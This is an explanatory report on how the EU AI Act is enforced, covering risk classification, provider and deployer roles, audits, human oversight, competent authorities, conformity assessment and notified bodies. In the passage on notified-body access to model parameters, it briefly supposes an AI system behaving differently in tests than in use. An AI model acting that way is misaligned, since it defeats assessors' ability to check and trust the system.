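# How European authorities audit AI systems and check human oversight

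## The laws, the authorities and the basic terms

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties begin to apply in stages until August 2028. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of the European Commission, the EU's executive, the Act aims to promote the uptake of AI and to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy and the rule of law. The EU's two legislators, the Parliament and the Council, amended the Act in the summer of 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments postponed the strictest duties and gave the Commission new powers.

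Two other laws already affect AI systems. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the processing of personal data, whether or not AI is involved, and independent data protection authorities enforce it. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risks their services create and to undergo audits.

Each member state must name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems already on the market, and at least one notifying authority, which approves the outside assessors who examine some systems before sale. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and certain systems. Data protection authorities, equality bodies and state audit offices keep their mandates under other laws. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service,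 describes a hybrid system in which national enforcement still dominates. It also cites researchers who warn that enforcement may be uneven across countries.

### The four risk classes

The Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for, and the duties grow with the risk. Article 5 bans some practices, such as social scoring, or scraping the internet for faces to build a recognition database. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants' CVs, remain lawful but carry the heaviest duties. Their providers must manage risks, keep logs, control the quality of data and make human oversight possible. A third class carries transparency duties. A chatbot's users must be told that they are dealing with a machine, and AI-generated images must be detectable as such.

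All other systems, such as spam filters, are minimal-risk, and the Act places almost no obligations on them. The Commission describes this class as free of obligations, although the Act's general duty to support AI literacy among staff covers every provider and deployer. When the Commission prepared its 2021 proposal, the estimate was that 85% of AI systems would be minimal-risk. That figure is probably out of date, because chatbots and image generators have spread a great deal since then.

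A system can qualify as high-risk by two routes. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including employment, education, credit, policing, migration and the courts. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws. If a product under one of those laws needs an outside assessment, a system can count as high-risk when it is that product or a safety component of it. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page gives robot-assisted surgery as an example. The 2026 amendments narrowed this second route, so software that only adds convenience or improves performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

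Under certain conditions, a provider may conclude that a system whose use is listed in Annex III poses no significant risk of harm and is therefore not high-risk. The provider must record that assessment and register the system, and national authorities can ask to see the reasoning.

One technology can fall into several classes at once. The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere it counts as high-risk, and the organisation using it must also inform the people exposed to it. An examiner therefore has to establish a system's intended purpose and cannot classify it by its technique alone. Under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, this purpose comes from the provider's instructions, technical documentation and sales material. A provider that advertises a general text tool as a way to rank job candidates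 will find it hard to argue later that recruitment was not an intended use.

### Models and systems, providers and deployers

A model becomes part of a system when someone adds the other components that make it usable, such as an interface. OpenAI's GPT models are general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. ChatGPT, the service where people type their questions, is a system. The distinction matters because the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most systems.

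A provider develops a system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, such as a company that sells its own CV-sorting software. A deployer uses a system under its own authority in a professional capacity, such as an employer that screens applicants with that software. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe at home is neither. A city that commissions a system for checking benefit claims and runs it under its own name is both provider and deployer.

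A firm that turns someone else's general tool into a high-risk system becomes the provider of that system and takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then cooperate, which includes sharing documentation and known limitations and giving technical access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. This exception could matter a good deal, because the new provider may be unable to document a component if the component's maker has no duty to cooperate.

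### Four activities called "audit"

In this field, "audit" can mean at least four activities, which differ in who does them and what consequences the results have.

**Conformity assessment** is the process of demonstrating that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before it is sold or used. In seven of the eight areas in Annex III, the provider does this without an outside assessor, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. Biometric systems may need a notified body, which is an independent assessor that a member state has designated, and regulated products follow the procedures in their own safety laws. Once the system passes, the provider can attach the CE marking and sell it. For a CV-sorting tool, the marking will therefore be based on the provider's own judgement that the tool complies.

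**Market surveillance** is a public authority's supervision of systems already on the market. The authority can request documents, evaluate a system and impose fines. If it finds that a risky system breaks the rules, it can demand corrections, order a withdrawal, which stops further supply, or order a recall, which takes the system away from those already using it (the European Commission's *Article 79* page summarises the procedure). If the company does not act adequately, the authority can provisionally restrict or ban the system. These orders are binding, and the authority can issue them even if the system has a CE marking.

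The DSA requires very large platforms and search engines to undergo **independent audits** at least once a year, at their own expense. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the company has met its duties. An unfavourable opinion is not a finding of infringement and carries no fine, but the company must act on the auditor's recommendations or explain why it will not. The Commission can then open its own case.

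These audits also matter for the AI Act. Where an AI system is part of a very large platform, the legislators made the DSA's risk assessments, mitigation measures and audits the "first point of entry" for assessing it. The public supervisor may therefore read a report that the company has paid for among its first documents. However, under the recitals to the European Union's amending regulation, authorities may use information obtained under one of the two laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

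**State audit offices**, such as the Netherlands Court of Audit, examine how public bodies spend money and run their programmes, and increasingly examine the algorithms those bodies use. Their powers come from national law, not the AI Act, and they report mainly to parliaments. They usually make recommendations. A critical report can embarrass a ministry into changing a system, but the audit office generally cannot order the ministry to switch it off.

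Job titles do little to distinguish these activities. Since July 2026 the AI Office has had the power to appoint outside "auditors" to help it with market surveillance of the systems it supervises, but their work has little in common with a DSA audit.

### Two senses of "oversight"

Human oversight, in the sense of Article 14 of the Act, is the ability of the people assigned to a system to understand its output, question it, override it and stop the system if necessary. In institutional oversight, public bodies supervise the companies and agencies that build and use AI. In the recruitment example, the recruiter provides human oversight and can reject the software's ranking and interview an applicant it placed last. The authority provides institutional oversight by asking for records showing how often recruiters do so.

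Human oversight of an AI system and supervision by an authority can each exist without the other. Doctors at a hospital may check every AI suggestion carefully without ever hearing from a regulator. A bank may answer every letter from its supervisor while its staff approve whatever score appears on the screen. The bank's staff show automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. An authority that only confirms that a company has appointed a reviewer learns very little about whether the reviewer catches mistakes.

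The AI Act's requirements for human oversight of high-risk systems do not yet apply. The closest provision that already applies is Article 4, on AI literacy, which the 2026 amendments weakened. Providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now take measures to support the development of that literacy, but need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. In *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, interprets the new wording as a less strict obligation and expects its practical meaning to depend on future guidance. On the plain text, an authority can already ask what training a company gives its reviewers, but it would struggle to find a breach of Article 4 simply because one reviewer had learned too little.

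### The timetable and the reasons for the delay

The main dates, after the amendments, appear in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*:

| Date | Rules that begin to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions, the definitions and the AI literacy duty |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models; deadline for member states to name their authorities |
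| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Two more prohibitions; end of the grace period for marking AI-generated content |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems under Annex I |

All provisions with start dates up to 2 December 2026 are now in force. The newest prohibitions cover AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The Commission counts these as one prohibition, so it lists nine prohibited practices rather than ten. A provider can break these rules without intending such output if the output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable safeguards.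 Examiners will therefore have to judge the quality of filters and other protections as well as the provider's stated purpose. The maximum fine for breaking these rules is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). For breaches of the marking duty, it is €15 million or 3%.

The postponed rules are those for high-risk systems, which were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III and 2 August 2027 for Annex I. Many systems will still be exempt at first after the new dates, because a system of a type already on the market stays outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. For example, if one unit of an Annex III system is lawfully sold in November 2027, every later copy of the same design will also be exempt. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even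 if their design has not changed.

The legislators gave two reasons for the postponement: the technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, traces the first delay. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to produce standards on high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. Following a harmonised standard is voluntary, but a provider that does so is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. Without a standard, the provider and the authority that checks it must each work out what a phrase like "human oversight" requires of the product.

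Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. In March 2026, Marcelin found only eight of the 27 countries on the Commission's list of national contact points. The Future of Privacy Forum, writing after the amendments appeared in July, still counted eight, three of them awaiting a final national decision. The list may be incomplete, since a country may have chosen an authority without notifying the Commission, but it gives little sign that the system was ready to start work in August 2026.

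The two delays also made each other worse. A provider of a biometric system may assess its own product only if it has applied harmonised standards or, where they exist, the Commission's substitute specifications. Otherwise a notified body must assess the product, and a national authority must first designate that body. If the original date had stood, some providers could have had no standard to apply and no notified body available to assess their product.

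The new dates will not move automatically if the standards are late again. The first harmonised standard, on quality management for providers of AI systems, came out in October 2026. The others were still in development at that point, fourteen months before the Annex III rules apply.

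## Working out which authority is responsible

Before examining a complaint about an AI system, an authority has to determine whether the system is high-risk and whether the case is its responsibility. For example, a city's personnel office might use a small vendor's tool to rank CVs and choose whom to interview. The tool scores each applicant by comparing their CV with the job description, then lists the best matches first. Recruiters are free to ignore the list. The vendor built the tool on a language model licensed from a much larger company, and the vendor and the city are in the same member state.

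### Classifying the system

Article 6 sets out two routes to high-risk status. Only the Annex III route applies here, because a CV-ranking tool is not part of a regulated product. Point 4(a) of the annex covers AI systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, including tools that filter applications or evaluate candidates. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain this wording in detail.

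The guidelines were due on 2 February 2026, according to *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, an article from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. The European Commission published a draft on 19 May but does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December. According to *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a blog post from the compliance company Secure Privacy, the final text will come at the end of the year. The final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but a vendor that departs from them should still expect to explain why.

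The tool must first be an AI system, meaning that it infers from its input how to generate predictions, recommendations or other outputs. A program that lists applications by the date they arrived would hardly qualify. The next step is to establish the tool's intended purpose. If the provider's sales material presents it as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly if they are feasible and foreseeable. Forbidding use in recruitment in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes that use.

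The vendor in the example will probably reply that the recruiters make the decision and the software only advises them. Under the draft guidelines, this does not affect whether a use falls under Annex III. A human reviewer does not change what the system is for, and human oversight is one of the duties that high-risk status brings. If having a reviewer took a system out of the high-risk class, a provider could add one on paper and escape the duty to make the reviewer's job possible.

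The European Commission's examples include a nearly identical tool. Recruiters can review, override or supplement its ranking, but it is still high-risk because its scores are a primary input to their decision. A tool that searches professional networks for candidates is also high-risk, even if the recruiters set all the search criteria themselves.

### The exemption in Article 6(3)

A system with a use listed in Annex III can be exempt from the high-risk class if it meets any one of four conditions. The provider does not have to show separately that the system is harmless, but the Commission wants each condition read narrowly because the exemption removes protections for fundamental rights. The examples below come from the draft guidelines.

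| Condition | What may qualify | What goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring or ranking the applications |
| Improving the result of a completed human activity | Flagging contradictions in finished work | Proposing a substantially different result |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Comparing completed eligibility checks for quality control | Proposing outcomes in live cases |
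| A task that prepares for an assessment | Showing an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending a decision in the individual case |

Human involvement has a limited role here. What people do before and after the system runs can help show that its task is procedural or preparatory. The condition on past decisions also requires human review. The system may flag a decision as unusual, but a person must properly reconsider the case, with all the original evidence, before changing anything.

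A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions. Profiling, a term the Act takes from the GDPR, is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as reliability, health or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, since it need not involve judgement or prediction. In hiring, the people profiled need not be the applicants. The European Commission describes a system that looks for departures from a company's usual hiring decisions and, in doing so, evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. That system might have met the condition on past decisions, but it is not exempt because it profiles the recruiters.

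The city's CV-ranking tool fails on both grounds because scoring applicants is more than a procedural or preparatory task, and the score is an evaluation of a person's suitability based on personal data.

Other recruitment software is harder to classify, and a single added function can make it high-risk. A program that writes job descriptions from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications can use the exemption. If the program chooses the qualifications itself, or compares CVs with the description and recommends candidates, it is high-risk. A vendor cannot avoid this classification by dividing its product into modules. For example, one module might extract skills from CVs, another compare them with the vacancy and a third rank the candidates. The Commission would assess all three as one system if their joint output materially influences decisions about individuals. It would apply the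 same approach to AI agents that work together.

A provider that uses the exemption must keep a record, which should describe the system's intended purpose, identify the condition that applies, and explain why the use falls under Annex III and why the system does not profile anyone. If an authority finds that the provider misclassified the system to avoid the high-risk duties, it can fine the provider.

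The 2026 amendments shortened the public register entry for exempted systems but kept the duty to register. But a provider that believes its product falls outside Annex III altogether does not need the exemption, so it has nothing to register. The authority would have to find such a product through a complaint or its own market checks, and a wrong classification would probably last longest in these cases.

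Until December 2027, all of this is preparation, because an authority can classify the CV tool but cannot enforce the high-risk duties against its vendor. The prohibitions already apply and take precedence, so no safeguard can make a recruitment system lawful if it falls under one of them.

### The rules on competence

National authorities are responsible by default, including for the CV tool in its original form. Because the vendor licensed its model from an unrelated company, the national authority can examine both the vendor and the city.

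Marcelin notes that a separate body may check high-risk systems in finance and law enforcement. The financial supervisor normally checks a bank's system, but only if the system is directly connected with financial services. A credit-scoring model would meet that test, but the bank's CV-ranking tool probably would not. For police systems, a country must choose its data protection authority or a body with comparable guarantees of independence.

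The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions, bodies and agencies handle personal data. Under the AI Act, it is also their market surveillance authority and can fine them, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*.

National authorities supervise AI systems by default, and the largest exception is the AI Office's exclusive competence, which the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) redefined. Under the amended Article 75(1), the AI Office supervises systems built on a general-purpose model if the same provider, or companies in the same undertaking, developed both the model and the system. It also supervises systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine designated under the DSA.

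Four kinds of system stay with national authorities even if their provider also made the model:

- systems related to products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices;
- systems for critical infrastructure under point 2 of Annex III, such as electricity and water supply;
- systems provided by law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions, to the extent that they fall under Article 74(6);
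- systems for the administration of justice under point 8 of Annex III.

In general, the legislators made these exceptions because some sectors already have specialised supervision. The exceptions do not cover systems in very large platforms, which the AI Office supervises whatever their sector. The exception for justice covers only part of point 8 and leaves out systems intended to influence elections, so a company that builds such a system on its own general-purpose model will deal with the AI Office.

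Exclusive competence covers the provider, and covers a deployer only if it is also the provider or belongs to the same undertaking. National authorities still supervise all other deployers, except the EU bodies that the EDPS supervises.

### Changing the facts of the example

Small changes to the example can move the case to another authority, or split it between two.

| Facts | Who supervises the vendor | Who supervises the user |
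|---|---|---|
| A city uses the tool, and the vendor licensed the model from another company | National authority | National authority |
| The vendor also made the general-purpose model | AI Office | National authority |
| The tool is part of a very large platform | AI Office | National authority |
| An EU agency uses the tool, and the vendor licensed the model | National authority | EDPS |

**The vendor made the model.** This changes who supervises the vendor only if the model is general-purpose. If the vendor trained a small model that can only compare CVs with vacancies, the national authority keeps the case. If the vendor or a sister company developed a language model that can perform a wide range of tasks, the AI Office takes over supervision of the vendor. None of the four exceptions keeps the vendor under the national authority, because employment is point 4 of Annex III. The city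 is an unconnected customer, so its supervision does not change.

Two authorities are now responsible for checking human oversight. The AI Office examines the vendor's design, including whether the screen lets a recruiter see why an applicant came last. The national authority examines whether the recruiters have the time and training to look. Each needs the other's findings to judge the oversight well. The law partly addresses this by requiring the national authority to assist the AI Office if the Office needs access to the city's data or AI system.

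**The tool sits in a very large platform.** Suppose the city's recruiters use the tool inside a professional network that the Commission has designated under the DSA. The AI Office supervises the tool's provider, whoever made the model. If the network's owner also developed the tool, the AI Office supervises the owner as both provider and deployer. If the small vendor supplies the tool to the network instead, then on a literal reading the AI Office supervises the vendor, while national authorities still supervise the network's owner, as an unrelated deployer, for its own duties under the AI Act. The owner could change that by offering the tool under its own name, which would make it the provider.

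**An EU agency uses the tool.** The EDPS supervises the agency. The vendor is a private company, so it still answers to the national authority for the product it sells. It is less clear who supervises the vendor if it also made the underlying model. Article 75(1) would then place the vendor under the AI Office, but a recital to the amending regulation excludes systems used by EU bodies from the AI Office's competence. Recitals help to interpret an article but cannot override it, so the AI Office would most likely supervise the vendor and the EDPS would supervise the agency, though the wording leaves room for dispute.

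### Asking the AI Office to act

A national authority may find a problem that it has no power to pursue. In the example, applicants might complain that the tool ranks older candidates too low. If the vendor made the model, the authority can examine how the city uses the ranking, but it cannot open its own case against the vendor under the AI Act.

The authority can instead ask the AI Office to assess the matter. It needs "well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect an infringement, and it must send the request through its country's single point of contact, the body that represents the national authorities in dealings with other countries and the EU. The request must name the company and set out the facts, the provisions the company may have broken and the reasons for the suspicion. It should also describe any harmful effects.

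The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request. Within four months, it must tell the contact point whether it intends to use its powers and, if not, why. If it goes ahead, it must report major developments and the outcome.

The four-month limit applies only to this answer, and the article sets no penalty if the AI Office misses the deadline. An investigation can take much longer. The AI Office must give reasons for a refusal, but a refusal does not return the case to the national authority. It could therefore leave the vendor with no supervisor willing to act under the AI Act, although a data protection authority could still pursue a breach of the GDPR.

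The procedure also depends on a national contact point. A country that has not designated one will find it hard to send a valid request, and by the available counts many countries had none in 2026.

### How far the member states have got

The eight countries on the Commission's list of contact points were Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain. Only the choices made by Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain were still awaiting final adoption.

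The Commission's list understates what countries have done. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs a reference website on the Act, reviewed all 27 countries on 17 June 2026. It found that nine had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority. Four of these, Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta, were missing from the list, even though the Danish law had been in force since August 2025. Another twelve had a bill, an announcement or one of the two authorities. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had designated neither.

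The number has probably risen since June, when Germany's bill was awaiting votes in both chambers of parliament and Poland's lower house had just passed its bill. Still, two thirds of the member states had not finished designating their authorities ten months after the deadline of 2 August 2025. The European Commission can open infringement proceedings against countries that fail to designate an authority.

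### Four national designs

The Act largely lets each country decide how to organise its authorities, and the results range from one central regulator to more than a dozen existing bodies. The table shows the arrangements in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

| Country | Market surveillance authorities | Coordination | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | A specialised AI agency, with sectoral authorities | The AI agency is the contact point | Agency created in 2023; further legislation in draft |
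| Germany | The Federal Network Agency | One main authority | Government bill before parliament |
| Netherlands | Ten sectoral authorities | The data protection authority and the digital infrastructure inspectorate coordinate | Draft law of April 2026 |
| Ireland | Fifteen existing bodies | A minister is the contact point until a new National AI Office takes over | In force since 2025 |

Under the German government's bill, a rejected job applicant would have an obvious place to complain, while an applicant in Ireland would first have to work out which of fifteen bodies deals with recruitment. However, that body may well know more about employment than a network regulator does. Ireland planned to open its National AI Office by 2 August 2026, partly to provide central coordination.

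All these authorities must work independently and impartially, but their ties to government differ. Spain's agency is autonomous but belongs to the ministry for digital transformation. Ireland's first contact point was its enterprise minister, and Hungary has gone further by making its minister for enterprise development the market surveillance authority. These arrangements may cause little trouble when the authority examines a private company, but they are more awkward when the deployer is a city or another ministry, because one part of government then has to investigate another. The Dutch data protection authority is in a stronger position because the GDPR already guarantees its independence.

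Germany and the Netherlands also plan to have the same bodies carry out market surveillance and approve outside assessors. This keeps scarce expertise in one place, but an authority that finds a serious fault in a certified product may have to ask whether it should have approved the assessor who passed the product.

The number of authorities is a poor measure of their capacity. The Act requires adequate money, staff and technical resources but sets no minimum headcount. Total staff numbers can also be misleading. For example, most employees of Germany's Federal Network Agency regulate energy, telecommunications and other networks, and a Dutch financial supervisor also supervises banks. A better measure would be the number of people who can test an AI system and the share of their time set aside for it.

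### The case for central and for national enforcement

The legislators centralised supervision to make it coherent. When a company makes both a model and the system built on it, the AI Office is already responsible for the model, where a fault in the system may originate. A separate national authority would have to reconstruct much of what the AI Office knows. National authorities could also reach different conclusions about the same product sold across the EU, which is the unevenness that the researchers cited by Marcelin fear.

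National authorities have few ways to prevent that unevenness among themselves. Under the GDPR, data protection authorities must cooperate on cross-border cases through a "one-stop shop". Marcelin contrasts that system with the AI Act, which relies more on the European AI Board. The Board consists of one representative from each member state, with the EDPS and the AI Office as observers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Jean Carberry chairs it. The Board's role is advisory, so it can share expertise and offer guidance but cannot decide a case for a national authority that gets it wrong or does nothing.

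The argument for national enforcement is strongest when the problem is how people use a system. To find out whether a city's recruiters ever depart from an AI system's ranking, an investigator has to interview them, read their files and understand local employment rules. A national authority can do this in the local language and may already know the organisation. Specialised supervisors also know what normally goes wrong in a hospital or a bank, with or without AI.

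The AI Office could also become a bottleneck. The European Parliament and Council added a requirement that the Office receive adequate resources, but made this subject to the EU's normal budget procedure, so the money is not guaranteed. With limited staff, the Office will have reason to concentrate on the largest companies. A small vendor that has trained its own general-purpose model may get little attention, and the national authority will have no power to take up the case, even if it has time.

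On balance, the division in Article 75(1) is sensible, because a product's design is the same in every country while its use varies between offices. But centralisation does not make up for weak national authorities. National authorities supervise the city in the example whether the vendor licenses its model, trains its own or sells through a very large platform. If the country has no working authority, nobody will check under the AI Act how the city's recruiters use the ranking, even if the AI Office examines the tool thoroughly.

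## Assessing a high-risk system before it goes on the market

The vendor of the CV-ranking tool must show that the tool meets the Act's requirements before selling it to the city. The requirements cover risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, information for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. This duty and the other high-risk rules start to apply to the CV tool in December 2027. The rules for approving notified bodies have applied since August 2025, because these assessors have to be in place first.

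### The provider's own check

The Act calls the provider's own check "internal control". *Annex VI* (2024), a copy of the official text published by the German data protection company DATUREX, sets out the procedure in about a hundred words. The provider first verifies that its quality management system, the written policies and procedures by which it designs, tests and monitors its products, complies with Article 17. It then examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements. It also verifies that the design process and the monitoring planned for after the sale are consistent with that documentation.

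The CV tool must take this route. The vendor might start by confirming that it has a procedure for testing each new version for bias. It would then read the test results, decide whether the ranking is accurate enough for recruitment, and compare the file with what its developers did. If the tool passes, the vendor signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE marking and registers the tool in an EU database. Annex VI does not require the person who checks the tool to be independent of the people who built it.

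The vendor will need help from the company that licensed it the language model, because the vendor cannot otherwise know how that company trained the model or where it tends to fail. Under the European Union's amending regulation, the two companies must set out in a written agreement what information, technical access and other assistance the vendor will get. The regulation also lets smaller companies submit their technical documentation on a simplified form. Their quality systems can be proportionate to their size, but must be rigorous enough to ensure compliance.

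### Assessment by a notified body

Suppose another company sells software that picks banned supporters out of a stadium crowd by their faces. This is remote biometric identification, which may need an outside assessment. The European Commission's *Annex VII* page sets out the procedure:

1. The provider applies to a notified body for approval of its quality management system. It lists the AI systems covered and declares that it has not lodged the same application with another body.
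2. The notified body decides whether the quality system meets Article 17 and gives its reasons.
3. The provider applies separately for an assessment of the technical documentation of the system it wants to sell.
4. The notified body examines the documentation. It can demand further evidence or tests, and if the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
5. The notified body issues a certificate or refuses one, with detailed reasons. If the training data fall short, the provider must retrain the system before applying again.
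6. After approval, the notified body audits the quality system periodically and may test certified systems again.

The notified body gets full access to the training, validation and testing data where its task requires it. It can access the model itself, including its parameters, only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means of verifying compliance and made a reasoned request. This restriction may matter little for the stadium software, since assessors can learn a lot by running the system on test images of their own and counting the errors for different groups of people. It would matter more if they suspected that the system behaved differently in tests than in use.

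Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that Annex VI has no equivalent of the periodic audits. The CV vendor checks its quality system once, and no assessor visits a year later to see whether its staff still follow it.

### Which systems need an outside assessor

| System | Procedure | Notified body |
|---|---|---|
| Points 2 to 8 of Annex III, including the CV tool | Annex VI | Not involved |
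| Biometric system, with harmonised standards or common specifications fully applied | Annex VI or VII, as the provider chooses | Optional |
| Any other biometric system | Annex VII | Required |
| Product under Section A of Annex I, such as a medical device | The procedure in the product's own law, with the AI Act's requirements added | Depends on that law |

Common specifications are the Commission's substitutes for missing standards. If a biometric system that needs outside assessment is intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority assesses it instead of a notified body. A system that falls under both Annex III and a product law in Section A follows the product law's procedure.

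Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. If the product contains a high-risk AI system, the manufacturer can do this only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. This arrangement no longer covers machinery, which the 2026 amendments moved to Section B of Annex I. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

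Most of the procedures in the product laws were written without AI in mind, and Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's national accreditation body, doubt that all of them suit it. Some involve examining a specimen of the product without looking at the manufacturer's quality system. That may be enough for a lift component, but an AI system can get worse as it keeps learning, or become more biased as its own outputs feed back into its data, so much depends on whether the manufacturer notices and how it responds.

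The Commission's proposed amendments would have required an assessment of the quality system for all these products. Jacobs and colleagues warned that the proposal also deleted the rules on examining the technical documentation, so some products could have passed without anyone testing the AI system itself. The final text also requires an assessment of the quality system, but it keeps the notified body's powers to examine data and run tests.

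Another gap they identified remains. A product's AI component is high-risk only if the law covering that product requires an outside assessment, and EU law on medical devices exempts most custom-made devices from one. Custom-made diagnostic software whose mistakes could kill a patient can therefore fall outside the high-risk class and be subject to none of its duties.

### How an assessor becomes a notified body

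A testing company that wants to assess AI systems applies to the notifying authority in its country. DATUREX's *Recital 126* (2024) lists the main requirements as independence, competence, no conflicts of interest and suitable cybersecurity. The company must be independent of the providers it assesses and of their competitors, and it may not sell consultancy that would compromise its judgement.

The preferred way to prove competence is accreditation, in which a public accreditation body attests that the company meets the relevant standard. For Annex VII, the European association of accreditation bodies recommends the standard for organisations that certify products, according to Jacobs and colleagues. The association rejected the narrower standard for auditors of management systems because Annex VII also involves judging the product's technical file.

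If the company passes, the authority notifies the Commission and the other member states. The notification must specify the assessment activities, the procedures and the types of AI system concerned, according to Springlex's *Article 30 Notification procedure* (2024), a copy of the original article. The company can start work if nobody objects within two weeks, or within two months if it has no accreditation certificate. It must then tell the notifying authority about every certificate it issues, refuses or withdraws (Springlex's *Article 45 Information obligations of notified bodies* (2024) gives the list). The authority could use these reports to identify a company that never refuses a certificate.

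The amendments added Annex XIV, a list of codes that limit what each body may assess. Eleven codes correspond to product laws and three to types of biometric system (remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition). Another eight describe the technology, such as text processing, image and video processing, or generative AI. The stadium software would probably need an assessor with the codes for remote biometric identification and for images and video, so a body with expertise only in voice analysis could not assess it.

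No code exists for recruitment, education or credit, because providers in those areas assess their own systems. The CV vendor could still pay a consultant to examine its tool, but the consultant's report would not be a certificate under the Act.

### Shortcuts for existing product assessors

Many companies already assess medical devices, lifts or other products as notified bodies under the laws in Section A of Annex I. The amendments are meant to spare them a second full procedure for designation under the AI Act. If the product law provides for it, a company can submit a single application and go through one assessment for both the product law and the AI Act. A company designated under several product laws has to apply only once under the AI Act, and the designation then covers all of those laws.

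Existing bodies can also temporarily assess the AI in the products they already handle, if their earlier notification included an assessment of their independence, integrity and competence against the AI Act's criteria. This condition may exclude bodies with little experience of AI. Existing bodies must apply for full designation by 28 January 2028.

The wording leaves it unclear what happens after that date. A recital describes the power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, but the article sets a deadline only for the application and no end date for the power. The duties for products start in August 2028, so if the recital is right, a body that applied on time and is still waiting for a decision would lose its power about six months before manufacturers have to comply. The article can also be read, more sensibly, as letting the body continue while it waits. Assessors of biometric systems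 have no such temporary power, even though the duties for those systems start eight months earlier.

### When the Commission is in charge

Article 75(1e) makes the AI Office responsible for the outside assessment of any high-risk system that needs one and falls under the Office's exclusive competence. A recital gives this responsibility to the Commission instead, but the AI Office is part of the Commission, so the difference is unlikely to matter. The Commission must entrust the assessment to a notified body, which acts on its behalf, and can withdraw the task immediately if the body does it badly. The provider pays the notified body directly.

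The arrangement will mainly concern biometric systems, since national authorities will still handle most systems in regulated products. It would cover, for example, emotion recognition software that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It would not affect the CV tool, even if the vendor had made the underlying model, because recruitment systems need no outside assessment.

### How many bodies are ready

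The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of notified bodies and the activities each may carry out, according to its *Article 35* page. No official count of bodies designated under the AI Act had been found by early December 2026, and the number is probably very small or zero. In May, Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, expected that designation procedures might be able to start in early 2027, once EU and national implementing rules were in place. That would leave roughly a year and a half before the deadline to designate the bodies and then assess the devices. Team-NB predicted bottlenecks as the deadline approaches.

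The association has an interest in easier designation for its members, but it also has direct experience of how long the process takes. It had already warned the previous October that a shortage of assessors could "massively hinder" the regulation of AI devices, as Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup*. Since May, the legislators have removed one obstacle by supplying the codes in Annex XIV, but they could not set up the missing national authorities.

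### Standards and the presumption of compliance

The Act sets out what a high-risk system must achieve and leaves most of the technical detail to standards. For example, a recruiter must be able to interpret the CV tool's output, but the Act does not specify how much explanation the screen should show. Once the Commission cites a standard in the Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. An authority can still find fault with the product, but it has to show why following the standard was not enough.

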